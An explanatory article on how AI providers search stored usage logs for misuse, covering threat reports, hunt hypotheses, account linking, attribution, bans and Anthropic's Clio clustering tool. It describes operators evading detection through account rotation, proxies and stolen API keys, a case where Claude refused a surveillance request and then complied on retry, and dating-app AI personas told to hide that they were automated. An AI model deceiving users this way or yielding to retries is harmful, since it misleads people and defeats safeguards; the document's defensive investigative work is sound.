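# Searching Stored AI Conversations for New Kinds of Misuse

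## AI usage logs and the practice of searching them for misuse

Companies that run AI models keep records of what people ask and what the models answer. Automated tests screen much of this traffic, but they catch only the kinds of harm their makers had in mind. Investigators therefore also search the stored records for harmful uses the tests missed.

One such search began when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told its rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic's investigators then looked for coordinated fake political activity in Kenya. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), they found an account that had Claude write tweets in batches of exactly fifty and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in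 electricity prices. The account's owner used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. Anthropic removed the account and built automatic detection around the pattern. It judged that the campaign had reached no real audience.

A tweet praising a minister breaks no rule, so someone had to search for the instructions and repetition that revealed the campaign.

A *usage log* is the stored record of an AI service's use. A *detection rule* is any automated test that flags or blocks use, from a keyword match to a *classifier*, which is a model trained to score text or activity for a defined kind of harm. A *hunt* is a search of stored usage logs, started by a hypothesis or a lead, for misuse that no existing detection rule flagged. A *lead* is what starts the hunt, such as OpenAI's tip in the Kenyan case, an odd flag, a known bad address or a suspicion about a type of harm.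 The Kenyan case counts as a hunt, not the follow-up to an alarm, because Anthropic mentions no earlier flag on the account.

In a much broader search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts worth reviewing. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the figure is not a count of violations. Some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the same work could serve medicine or weapons.

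### What a usage log contains

The evidence Anthropic cites in its case studies gives a fair picture of what a log can contain. The company labels each group of actors it investigates with a GTG ("Generative Threat Group") number. The Kenyan operation is GTG-54004.

| Part of the log | What investigators learned from it in one case |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Iranian propagandists hid behind foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that mask a user's location), then named their institutions and roles in conversation |
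| System prompts (standing instructions to the model) | A dating-app studio ordered its AI personas never to disclose that they were automated |
| Outputs | A post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, matched Claude's text exactly |
| Tool calls (the model's requests to run other software) | A Chinese-speaking group made thousands of calls to a decompiler while looking for flaws in security appliances |
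| Account data | A reseller opened an account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it |
| Payment data | Nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba relied on virtual payment cards, among other disguises |
| IP addresses and other network data | Two Chinese surveillance operations shared an exit point of the same commercial VPN |
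| Safety flags and classifier scores | Flagged content helped to link the builder of air-defence targeting software to Chinese military research institutions |

Some logs also hold short machine-written summaries of conversations, which let investigators survey far more traffic than they could read. Several entries in the table are *indicators*, which are traces that can link activity to an actor, such as a domain, an IP address, a file name or a repeated prompt template. Indicators are useful because an investigator who has found one account can search the whole log for others that share its VPN exit or prompt template.

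### Who holds the log

The AI company is the obvious holder of usage logs, and only it can compare conversations across all its customers. But many businesses reach a model through a cloud host, in which case the host, the business, or both may hold the records. Raae_ and Chavarria (2025), in *The invisible attack surface*, describe how this works for customers of Microsoft, their employer. The customer's security staff can search prompts, responses, the documents the model drew on, token counts (tokens are word fragments), IP addresses and the software that made each request. They first have to turn on much of this logging, including prompt capture. A business that does so gets a good view of AI use by its own staff and applications, but can't see anyone else's.

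Resellers buy or steal access to AI models and pass other people's requests through their own accounts. One account that Anthropic investigated exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. The provider sees all of these requests under one name, so the reseller may be the only party that knows who made each one. Some resellers save the conversations without their users' knowledge, to sell to AI developers as training data rather than for safety. Anthropic traced purchased transcripts of this kind to the Chinese company SenseTime.

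Sometimes there is no log to search. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing, with exceptions that vary by provider. A model that runs on its user's own machines leaves no record with any AI company. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a mass surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but cannot see how the platform is used.

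### Where the method comes from

Hunting is borrowed from network security. TaoSecurity's blog post *Control "Monitoring" is Not Threat Monitoring* (2009) criticised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for using "monitor" to mean that agencies should keep checking their own security measures. It argued that this is different from watching for attackers, and that only watching for attackers would make a difference against modern adversaries.

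Control RA-10 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls for a threat hunting capability that searches for signs of compromise and can "detect, track, and disrupt threats that evade existing controls". All threat hunting is based on the assumption that someone has already got past the firewall and intrusion alarms undetected. Under a related provision, an organisation that learns of a new vulnerability reviews its historic logs to see whether anyone exploited it before it was known.

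Hunters can't search for something as vague as "somebody got in", so they narrow it to a hypothesis that the records could support or refute. *TTP-Based Hunting* (2021), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, starts from attackers' known tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Analysts extract the techniques from intelligence about past attacks, write queries that should detect them, and refine the queries with colleagues who act as attackers. They also ask the people who run the system which innocent activity will trigger the queries.

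Raae_ and Chavarria apply the same routine to AI logs. One of their hypotheses is that humans sleep and scripts don't, so heavy use at night may point to unsanctioned automation or to theft of data. Their query works through it in steps:

1. Estimate each user's time zone from the hour of the day at which that user is busiest.
2. Take the last 30 days of AI use and keep only what falls on a weekend or between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. local time.
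3. List every combination of user and IP address that still reaches 500 requests or 20,000 tokens.

The query as printed adds the time zone correction when it should subtract it, so a New York employee whose busiest hour in winter is 2 p.m. appears to be busiest at midnight. Raae_ and Chavarria warn that the estimate is rough and needs checking for each user. The error still illustrates MITRE's advice about innocent activity, because a hunter who did not know the office's normal hours could mistake half the staff for suspects.

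The main difference between searching conversations and searching a network is that the intruder in a conversation is usually a customer. NIST lists unusual network traffic, unusual file changes and malicious code as signs of compromise, and these are mostly things that should not be on the network at all. A person who misuses an AI service has signed up and typed requests like everyone else, so the hunter has to judge what the requests are for. One user at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic describes each request as mundane on its own, but together they served to route European goods to Russia around trade controls. *Distributed misuse* is misuse spread over many requests, sessions or accounts so that each part looks harmless. MITRE's remedy of asking the system owner what is normal is also hard to apply, because a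 provider with a vast number of unrelated customers has no such owner to ask.

People explain to a chatbot what they are trying to do, often early in an operation, whereas malware contains no such explanation. Anthropic notes that a social media company usually sees an influence operation once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see it when the operators are still choosing targets and drafting posts. But once the posts are live, Anthropic depends on public sources and other companies' data to learn what became of them.

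### How a hunt differs from its near relations

*Real-time blocking* stops a request or an answer while the service is processing it, usually based on a classifier's score. In May 2026 a classifier at Anthropic blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways relevant to how well it spreads and evades the immune system. The block alone revealed little about who was asking. Investigators followed it up and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, and tunnelled their traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. A hunt can reach beyond a single request in this way, but it has a longer *detection latency*, the time from the first harmful use to when the provider recognises it. It can also look back only as far as the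 *retention window*, the period for which the company keeps its logs.

Reviewers of automatic flags examine what the rules have already marked. Anthropic credits its "internal detections" with finding a commercial platform, built with Claude, for manipulating elections in Malaysia. After a rule flagged something, people investigated it. They then moved from reviewing flags to hunting, using the indicators they had recovered to map the rest of the operation.

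Incident response begins with a known victim. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that in the second quarter of 2026 an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of prepared instructions to help compromise an organisation's cloud infrastructure. Responders in such a case work backwards from the damaged systems to find out how the break-in happened, and they may find the AI tool among the evidence. A hunter in an AI company's logs starts with stored conversations and may never learn whether there was a victim.

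An audit examines an account already under suspicion to establish what it was used for. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones. At that stage, it was reading known accounts closely rather than searching for unknown actors, and it found only ordinary freelance work in eight of the nine.

In practice, one investigation often involves several of these activities, and published accounts do not always distinguish them. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. It attributes the discovery of two to outside tips, two to internal detections and five to internal or ongoing investigations. The last group looks like hunting, but "internal investigation" could also describe a case that began with a flag. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, which describes how the team works, likewise lists detection tools,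 enforcement staff, partners and open sources together as ways it learns of concerning activity.

### Threat reports since 2024

Most of what outsiders know about these searches comes from *threat reports*, in which an AI company describes misuse it found and stopped. The series began in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly disclosed that they had cut off five state-affiliated hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used the models for basic tasks such as research, translation and fixing code. OpenAI reported on covert influence operations that May. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) covered them again in October, during a year with many national elections.

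Other companies began publishing in 2025, with an analysis from Google in January and reports from Anthropic in March, August and November. The range of cases also widened. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in June, describes ten cases, including a job scam probably run from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. In that report, OpenAI called AI investigations "an evolving discipline"; the practice had been public for little more than a year.

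The tone of company reports changed in November 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that uses AI to alter its behaviour while it runs, and Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting on seven areas of harm, including conventional weapons and biology. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of possible biological weapons misuse on its own platform.

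The later reports also trace cases further beyond the AI company's own records. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) stressed that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that actors may use different AI models at different stages. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced some AI-generated social media posts to a self-described expert community in Israel, which had a website of copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. An October report covered another front organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of what this organisation published was apparently original research by local staff who did not know whom they worked for. ChatGPT's logs could therefore have held only part of that operation.

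Google's reports draw on more than its own usage logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) uses incident response by Google's security firm Mandiant and the group's own research, as well as activity in Gemini, Google's AI model. The November 2026 edition also covers the misuse of other companies' tools, whose usage logs Google does not hold.

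## How an investigation runs, from first lead to new detection rule

Anthropic describes its threat investigations as six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Most of the searching happens in the "investigate" step, so the table below splits the work into smaller steps. The order is simplified, because an indicator found while reading one account often becomes the next query.

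| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | A tip, a flag, a known indicator or a suspicion | A reason to look at some part of the log |
| Hypothesis | The lead | A claim that the log could contradict |
| Query | The hypothesis | A list of accounts or conversations |
| Sampling and reading | That list | A judgement of what the users were doing, and new indicators |
| Linking | Indicators | A set of accounts that seem to belong to one actor |
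| Open-source checks | Texts, names, hashtags and domains from the log | Evidence of what happened outside the AI service |
| Attribution | Everything so far | A named or described actor, with a level of confidence |
| Ban | The set of accounts | Loss of access, at least for a while |
| Sharing | Indicators | Leads for other companies |
| New detection rule | Whatever set the operation apart from normal use | An automated test for the next attempt |

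Companies publish a good deal about how their cases began and ended, but little about the steps in between. Anthropic's September 2026 report usually gives the origin of a case and often lists the domains and accounts involved, but it contains none of the queries that investigators ran. Raae_ and Chavarria published their queries, but these are only for use within a customer's own organisation.

### Kinds of lead

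A tip from outside is usually the most specific kind of lead, because someone else has already found part of the operation. GTG-04001 began with a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that follows the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic then found an account in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, whose Russian-speaking user produced daily material for the station Radio Lengo Songo. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The log also contained management work that listeners could not have learned about from the broadcasts. The user had Claude draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and then recommend which staff to fire based on scores for their articles.

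An investigator who starts from a tip can inherit the tipster's mistakes. In this case, All Eyes on Wagner supplied the lead and also confirmed the identities of the people in the network. The group did its own reporting, so Anthropic can fairly call the confirmation independent, but an error in that reporting could have affected both the lead and the confirmation.

Companies also share leads with each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, nicknamed "No Bell", that the company began investigating after a lead from Meta. A user who probably worked from Russia was using ChatGPT to write posts for Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets. Meta could see who administered the Pages, and OpenAI could see the Russian-language instructions that the user attributed to a manager.

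A flag from an existing detection rule identifies a specific account, but only for behaviour that someone thought to test for. The case of the Malaysian election platform, GTG-84005, began with such a flag, though Anthropic does not say what triggered it. The account's user had built dashboards to run about a thousand fake X accounts and a system to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The investigation that followed led to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to the platform. The indicators Anthropic published from that investigation include domains, hosting addresses, code repositories and fake profiles.

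Other leads come from following one subject for a long time. Anthropic credits continuing investigations of influence operations "in the region", which it does not name, with the discovery of GTG-54002, a network of about 70 fake local news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Someone who already followed that conflict might well notice this. A classifier that scored one article at a time would have had little evidence of misuse, since each article resembled ordinary news copy.

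It is not always clear how an investigation began. Anthropic attributes the Bangladeshi case, GTG-54006, only to "internal investigations". It attributes four of its six weapons cases to investigations into suspected weapons development, which suggests that the investigators started with a type of harm and no particular suspect. Automatic grouping of conversations and old cases can also suggest where to look. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the people behind a probable Russian influence operation had returned, and investigators who know an actor already have indicators to search for.

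Google can also start from the attack itself, because Google Threat Intelligence Group works with Mandiant's incident responders. In May 2026 Google reported finding an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes the attacker developed with AI. An investigator who starts from an exploit like this has to work backwards to identify the model the attacker used.

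### From a suspicion to a search

The clearest published example of a search that began with a hypothesis is Anthropic's 30-day sweep of activity associated with adversarial state institutions.

Anthropic does not state its hypothesis, but one can infer it from the surrounding cases. The company had found individual researchers using Claude for work on dangerous viruses and toxins, some of it in state-supported programmes. Anthropic seems to have run the sweep to find out whether institutions of this kind were doing more such work that nobody had yet noticed.

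The sweep selected activity by who was behind it, regardless of content. A search that started from classifier flags would probably have missed two projects on venoms and toxins, which Anthropic's biological classifier had let proceed largely unimpeded. The classifier worked as intended, since Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from obtaining known weapons, and these researchers were redesigning toxins or generating new ones, largely with medical aims. Searching by institution also brings in a lot of innocent research, which made up most of the roughly 35 efforts that Anthropic found.

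The result supports a weak form of the hypothesis. Some of the efforts had notable dual-use potential, so the individual cases were not the only ones. But the result doesn't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic does not say how many accounts or conversations it searched. Multiplying 35 by twelve would not give a yearly figure either, since a project that lasts several months would be counted again each month.

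Anthropic also leaves out:

- the institutions and the dates
- how it connected activity to an institution
- whether people read everything or only a sample
- what counted as a separate research effort, and how many of them raised concern
- what happened to the accounts.

The most important omission is probably how Anthropic connected activity to institutions. The sweep could cover only activity that Anthropic had already tied to an institution, so it may have missed the researchers who were best at hiding where they were.

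### A worked hypothesis (invented example)

The case below is invented, including all its numbers.

A consumer protection office warns an AI provider about fake landlords in Lisbon, Ghent and Leipzig. They advertise flats they don't own, say they have moved abroad, and promise to send the keys by courier once the deposit arrives. Victims have handed over the messages, which are fluent and in the local language. An investigator at the provider writes down the hypothesis that someone has used the provider's model in the last 60 days to write such messages for flats in several cities.

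If that is true, the log should contain an account with most of the following features:

- It writes as the owner of homes in several cities, under different names.
- It pastes in questions from would-be tenants and asks for replies in their language.
- It repeats the courier story with the names and addresses swapped.
- It asks for money before anyone has seen the flat.

Each feature has an innocent explanation. A letting agent writes about many flats, but usually under one company name and with viewings. A translator works in several languages, but probably for tenants as well as landlords. Someone who teaches fraud awareness may write the courier story many times, but has no real tenants to answer. The investigator therefore needs the combination, and the query in plain words is:

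1. Take every account that wrote about letting homes in three or more cities in the last 60 days.
2. Keep the accounts that signed as the owner under at least two names.
3. Keep those that asked for money before a viewing or offered to send keys.
4. For each one left, list the addresses, payment details and login IP addresses, and any sentence that also appears in the victims' messages.

Before running the query on real data, the investigator asks a colleague to write some imitation scam conversations and add them to a test copy of the log. If the query misses these, an empty result on the real log would not be evidence that the scam is absent.

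Suppose the real query returns 400 accounts. The investigator should read all of them, because sampling, though good for estimating how common something is, is a poor way to rule out something rare. If five of the 400 accounts belonged to the scam, a random sample of 100 would have about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of missing all five.

The best confirmation would be a model response that matches a victim's message and predates it. If the matching text entered the log after the victim received the message, the victim more likely pasted it into the chatbot to ask whether it was a scam.

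The hypothesis fails if the query finds the planted conversations, all 400 accounts prove innocent, and no earlier output matches the victims' messages. Even then, the scammers might be using another company's model or a service with zero data retention. They might also open a new account for each city, in which case the first line of the query would exclude them. The investigator can test that last possibility by dropping the three-city condition and grouping accounts by the wording of the courier story. This is a new hypothesis, so the investigator should say in advance what would refute it, to avoid widening the search each time it fails.

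### Reading the results and linking accounts

Companies disclose little about how they choose what to read. Anthropic refers to "sampled activity" in the Central African case and to sampled exchanges in the dating-app case, but gives no sample sizes. In the dating-app case, the AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and Anthropic says the deception and the money-making were not visible from inside any exchange. Investigators needed to see the business around the exchanges, because reading more of them one by one would not have revealed either.

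Reading conversations also produces indicators. The operator of GTG-54006, one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh, used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 image-generator prompts from Claude on each run. The operator wanted the material for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection.

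Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. Each total corresponds to 100 runs of the program, or fewer than four per account if the operator spread them evenly. A rule that looked for unusually heavy use by one account could easily have missed this activity. The fixed format is much easier to search for, because it stays the same when the operator changes accounts.

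A link is strong when it relies on a detail that unrelated people would be unlikely to share. The 70 fake news sites in GTG-54002 had separate names and apparent newsrooms, but the operator had registered their domains within ten weeks and hosted them behind a single deployment, which tied them to one account. The prompts for the sites also specified the same output structure, exact character limits, and three or four internal links per article.

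A shared network address is weaker evidence that requests come from the same operator. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access through the same proxy services. An investigator who treated the shared proxy as proof would have mistaken the three companies for one.

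Stolen API keys (the credentials software uses to access a model) can mislead an investigator even more. One French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, rotated among stolen keys so that the attack traffic blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic. An investigator who linked activity by account alone would suspect the victims of the theft.

Investigators can also link participants who share no infrastructure. Anthropic found no shared infrastructure in GTG-84006, an operation it ties to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, but connected the participants through a common AI agent platform and an identical playbook in every workspace. At least four of them worked for the movement's official media.

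OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is unusually open about which evidence was too weak to prove a connection. OpenAI linked two groups of X accounts because one reposted and amplified the other, and accounts from both quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. The accounts quoting it had all appeared in late 2025 and had few or no followers. One account had also posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had shared. OpenAI decided this overlap was not enough to prove a connection to that operation, which seems right because anyone could have copied the images.

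### Checking the log against outside evidence

To find out whether anyone published the model's answers, an investigator has to look outside the log, most simply by searching the public internet for the model's exact words. In a case involving the Russian network Rybar, OpenAI traced six of the seven tweets generated from one prompt to six different X accounts. The matches showed where the text came from, but they did not prove that the ChatGPT user controlled the accounts, because OpenAI could not confirm how the text had reached them.

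Dates help show whether a text appeared first in the conversation or online. In another case, a Russian-speaking user edited an article defending an alleged cult leader on 26 October 2025, and it appeared online the next day. Exact matching fails when someone alters the text. The "No Bell" user's articles appeared on one Ghanaian news site with their dashes removed, apparently to hide that AI had written them, and the text was garbled as a result.

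Investigators can also check the identities of people named in a log. Many of the "No Bell" articles named their author as Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's national research archive and the university's library and found nobody by that name. The author's photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

Text matching would have failed completely in a case involving a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned a hashtag, and OpenAI's investigators found it in posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so the status report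 was the only useful evidence in the log.

Operators can exaggerate in such paperwork because they want to impress their superiors and clients. The Russian and Iranian operators in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their successes. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the impact of the campaigns the operators mentioned. Stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. In the Malaysian case, the operator's dashboards recorded millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify.

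Checking sources outside the chat logs can change investigators' estimate of a case's size. When OpenAI looked into the supposed expert community in Israel, it reviewed 36 articles on the group's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The operators had not used ChatGPT for the articles, so the copying would not have appeared in its logs.

Investigators can also check their findings against another company's. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage actor, GTG-20006, was redirecting hotel guests' Wi-Fi traffic to send them malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch.

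### Naming the actor

Investigators can be confident that the same actor runs two accounts and still have little idea who that actor works for. In GTG-14022, a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor for government clients. In GTG-54002, it traced the fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who the agency's customers were.

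Anthropic does suggest that one or more of those customers had a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda. Its evidence includes 318 articles about the DRC. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, but the articles make up less than 4% of the network's known output. The early followers are better evidence, because most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to the DRC.

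Political content is weak evidence of who is paying an operator, because an enthusiastic unpaid supporter would produce the same log. The Bangladeshi operator's stories all favoured the Awami League, yet Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded them.

Language and working hours can help narrow down a user's location. OpenAI investigated accounts that wrote emails on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users typed in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but unusual in Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. A careful actor could fake both the language and the hours. Elaborate attacks used to suggest that a state was responsible, but Anthropic no longer considers technical skill a reliable clue because AI gives lone attackers similar abilities.

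### Bans, shared indicators and new rules

How well a ban works depends on how many of an operation's accounts investigators have identified. When Anthropic banned one pool of fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. But tracing takes time, and people can keep using the accounts that investigators leave open to do harm. Google Threat Intelligence Group also disables the projects associated with threat actors, as well as their accounts.

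Even a thorough ban may not last. The operator of the platform that served virologists, including those behind the chikungunya grant application, regained access within days of the May 2026 bans. Anthropic learned from the return that the operator was now sending sensitive biology prompts to more permissive models, and that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Bans also don't affect what an actor has already built. A weapons group in Yemen had completed an offline simulation toolkit that no longer needed Claude.

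Sharing indicators lets other companies look for the part of an operation that runs on their own services. Anthropic also gives some findings to governments. For GTG-54002, it published a sample of the fake news sites and the identifier of their shared deployment. For the dating apps, it published domains and an IP address but sent the details of the app store accounts privately to Apple and Google.

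A careless reader of such lists could harm the wrong people. Anthropic investigated a surveillance platform that sorted social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by their politics. Anthropic published the hashtags the platform tracked and warned that they do not indicate the actor. Anyone who ignored the warning and searched for those hashtags would find the people the platform was meant to watch.

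The last step is to turn the case into a detection rule. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to come back and has built detections around the operation's "behavioral signatures", which it does not publish. The simplest rule would look for batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. It would rarely flag an innocent user, but the operator could evade it by changing a number in the script. A rule against any bulk production of partisan Bengali headlines would be harder to evade but would also flag newspapers and campaign offices. A good rule targets something the actor can't easily give up, such as producing similar material from many accounts. Investigators can test a draft rule by running it over stored logs, checking that it finds the known accounts, and reading a sample of whatever else it flags.

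Some findings lead to changes other than a new detection rule. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and Anthropic is using the findings in model training. Google (2026) reports that it strengthened both its security controls and the Gemini models. Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin projects that no classifier could separate harmful from beneficial work in that field, because the same request can serve either purpose. It decided that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

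## Grouping conversations to find patterns nobody was looking for

The searches described so far started from a tip, a flag or a suspicion about a type of harm. An investigator who has none of these can have software sort a large sample of conversations by subject, then look for a group that seems out of place and form a hypothesis from it.

Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", and described it in December 2024 in the paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Other developers had already combined clustering with automatic summaries, but Clio applied the combination to millions of conversations with a major AI assistant. Anthropic contrasts Clio with the safety tests that companies run before a release, which rely on knowing what to look for. Nobody could read millions of conversations, but a model can, and Tamkin and colleagues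 estimated that a run on 100,000 cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

### How Clio forms its groups

A run starts with a random sample of conversations. Staff can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

The model then extracts *facets*, which are single attributes of a conversation. One facet is the user's overall request, which the model describes in at most two sentences, without names, places or other proper nouns. Anthropic tells it to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about harmful content. Other facets include the language and a concern score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (needs immediate review). An ordinary program fills in simple facets such as the number of turns.

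Next, a second model turns each request summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "recover a forgotten email password" would be close to "get back into a locked mailbox" even though the two phrases share almost no words.

Clio groups the embeddings into clusters with the k-means algorithm, after someone chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The aim is to make the sum over all conversations of minⱼ ‖e − cⱼ‖² small, where minⱼ ‖e − cⱼ‖² is the squared distance from a conversation's embedding e to the nearest of the centres c₁ to cₖ. Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them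 well.

Clio may use thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact numbers secret, because they could help someone work out how much coordinated activity could take place without showing up as a separate cluster.

A larger model then writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of up to ten words. It works from 50 random summaries inside the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to the cluster's centre. The outside summaries help the model choose a name that fits this cluster and not its neighbours. Anthropic gives "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as an example of a good name.

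Thousands of names are still too many to browse, so Clio also groups the clusters. It embeds their names and descriptions, divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to a category, and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. With L levels, n_base clusters at the bottom and n_top at the top, each level has (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) times as many clusters as the level below. For example, with 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has 100. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map and colour the clusters by a facet such as the concern score.

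When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it adds two protections to the rule against private details in summaries and cluster names. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. A model then audits the descriptions that remain and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

### A dozen invented requests

The requests below are invented, and each comes from a different account. Suppose that Clio sorts them into three clusters.

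| Summary of the request | Cluster |
|---|---|
| Choose shrubs for a shady garden | Gardening advice |
| Work out why tomato leaves are turning yellow | Gardening advice |
| Plan a vegetable bed for a small yard | Gardening advice |
| Identify a weed with purple flowers | Gardening advice |
| Find out which garden plants make people ill without tasting bitter | Gardening advice |
| Shorten a CV to one page | Job applications |
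| Write a cover letter for a nursing post | Job applications |
| Practise answers for a teaching interview | Job applications |
| Write a retired teacher's thank-you note to a knee clinic | Letters from grateful knee patients |
| Write a young mother's letter about her knee operation | Letters from grateful knee patients |
| Write a runner's message praising a knee surgeon | Letters from grateful knee patients |
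| Write a farmer's account of a quick recovery from knee surgery | Letters from grateful knee patients |

An investigator should look more closely at the knee patients because it is odd that so many people want the same kind of letter at the same time, even though people do thank their surgeons and none of the four letters breaks a rule. A clinic or its marketing firm may be inventing patients. If so, the accounts should share something else, such as a prompt template or a payment card, and some have probably written for other "patients" too. A teacher who set the letter as a language exercise could also have produced this cluster, so the investigator has to read the conversations before drawing a conclusion.

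Leaving names out of the summaries helps group similar conversations. If each letter praised a different surgeon, searching for a repeated name would find nothing, but the summaries would still look alike. The investigator has to go back to the log to find out which clinic is involved.

### How Anthropic tested it

Tamkin and colleagues had reviewers compare 200 conversations with their summaries, and 96% of the summaries were accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some requests. It tended to keep the more harmful ones, which helps when searching for misuse. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The model's concern scores agreed well with human scores (a rank correlation of 0.84).

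The team then tested the whole process on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. It had generated them in 15 languages on 20 everyday topics. Clio formed its own small clusters and matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. This placed 94% of the conversations under the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, the figure was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

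The topics in these tests averaged about a thousand conversations each. The results therefore show that Clio sorts common subjects well, but provide little evidence about whether it would separate five unusual conversations from a million ordinary ones.

The team tested privacy by running an automated auditor on 5,000 real conversations. The auditor, which had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* objects that this protection depends on a model following instructions and may not hold with the model's successors.

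Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let outside researchers run studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private facts from a local copy of Clio that held invented medical chats, and they dispute that the Imperial audit rules out such leaks.

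### What the safety team found

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final audit. Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of coordinated abuse that these runs uncovered. Many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic to produce spam. Another set of accounts used the same complex prompt to get Claude to engage in sexual role-play. A third group resold access to Claude.

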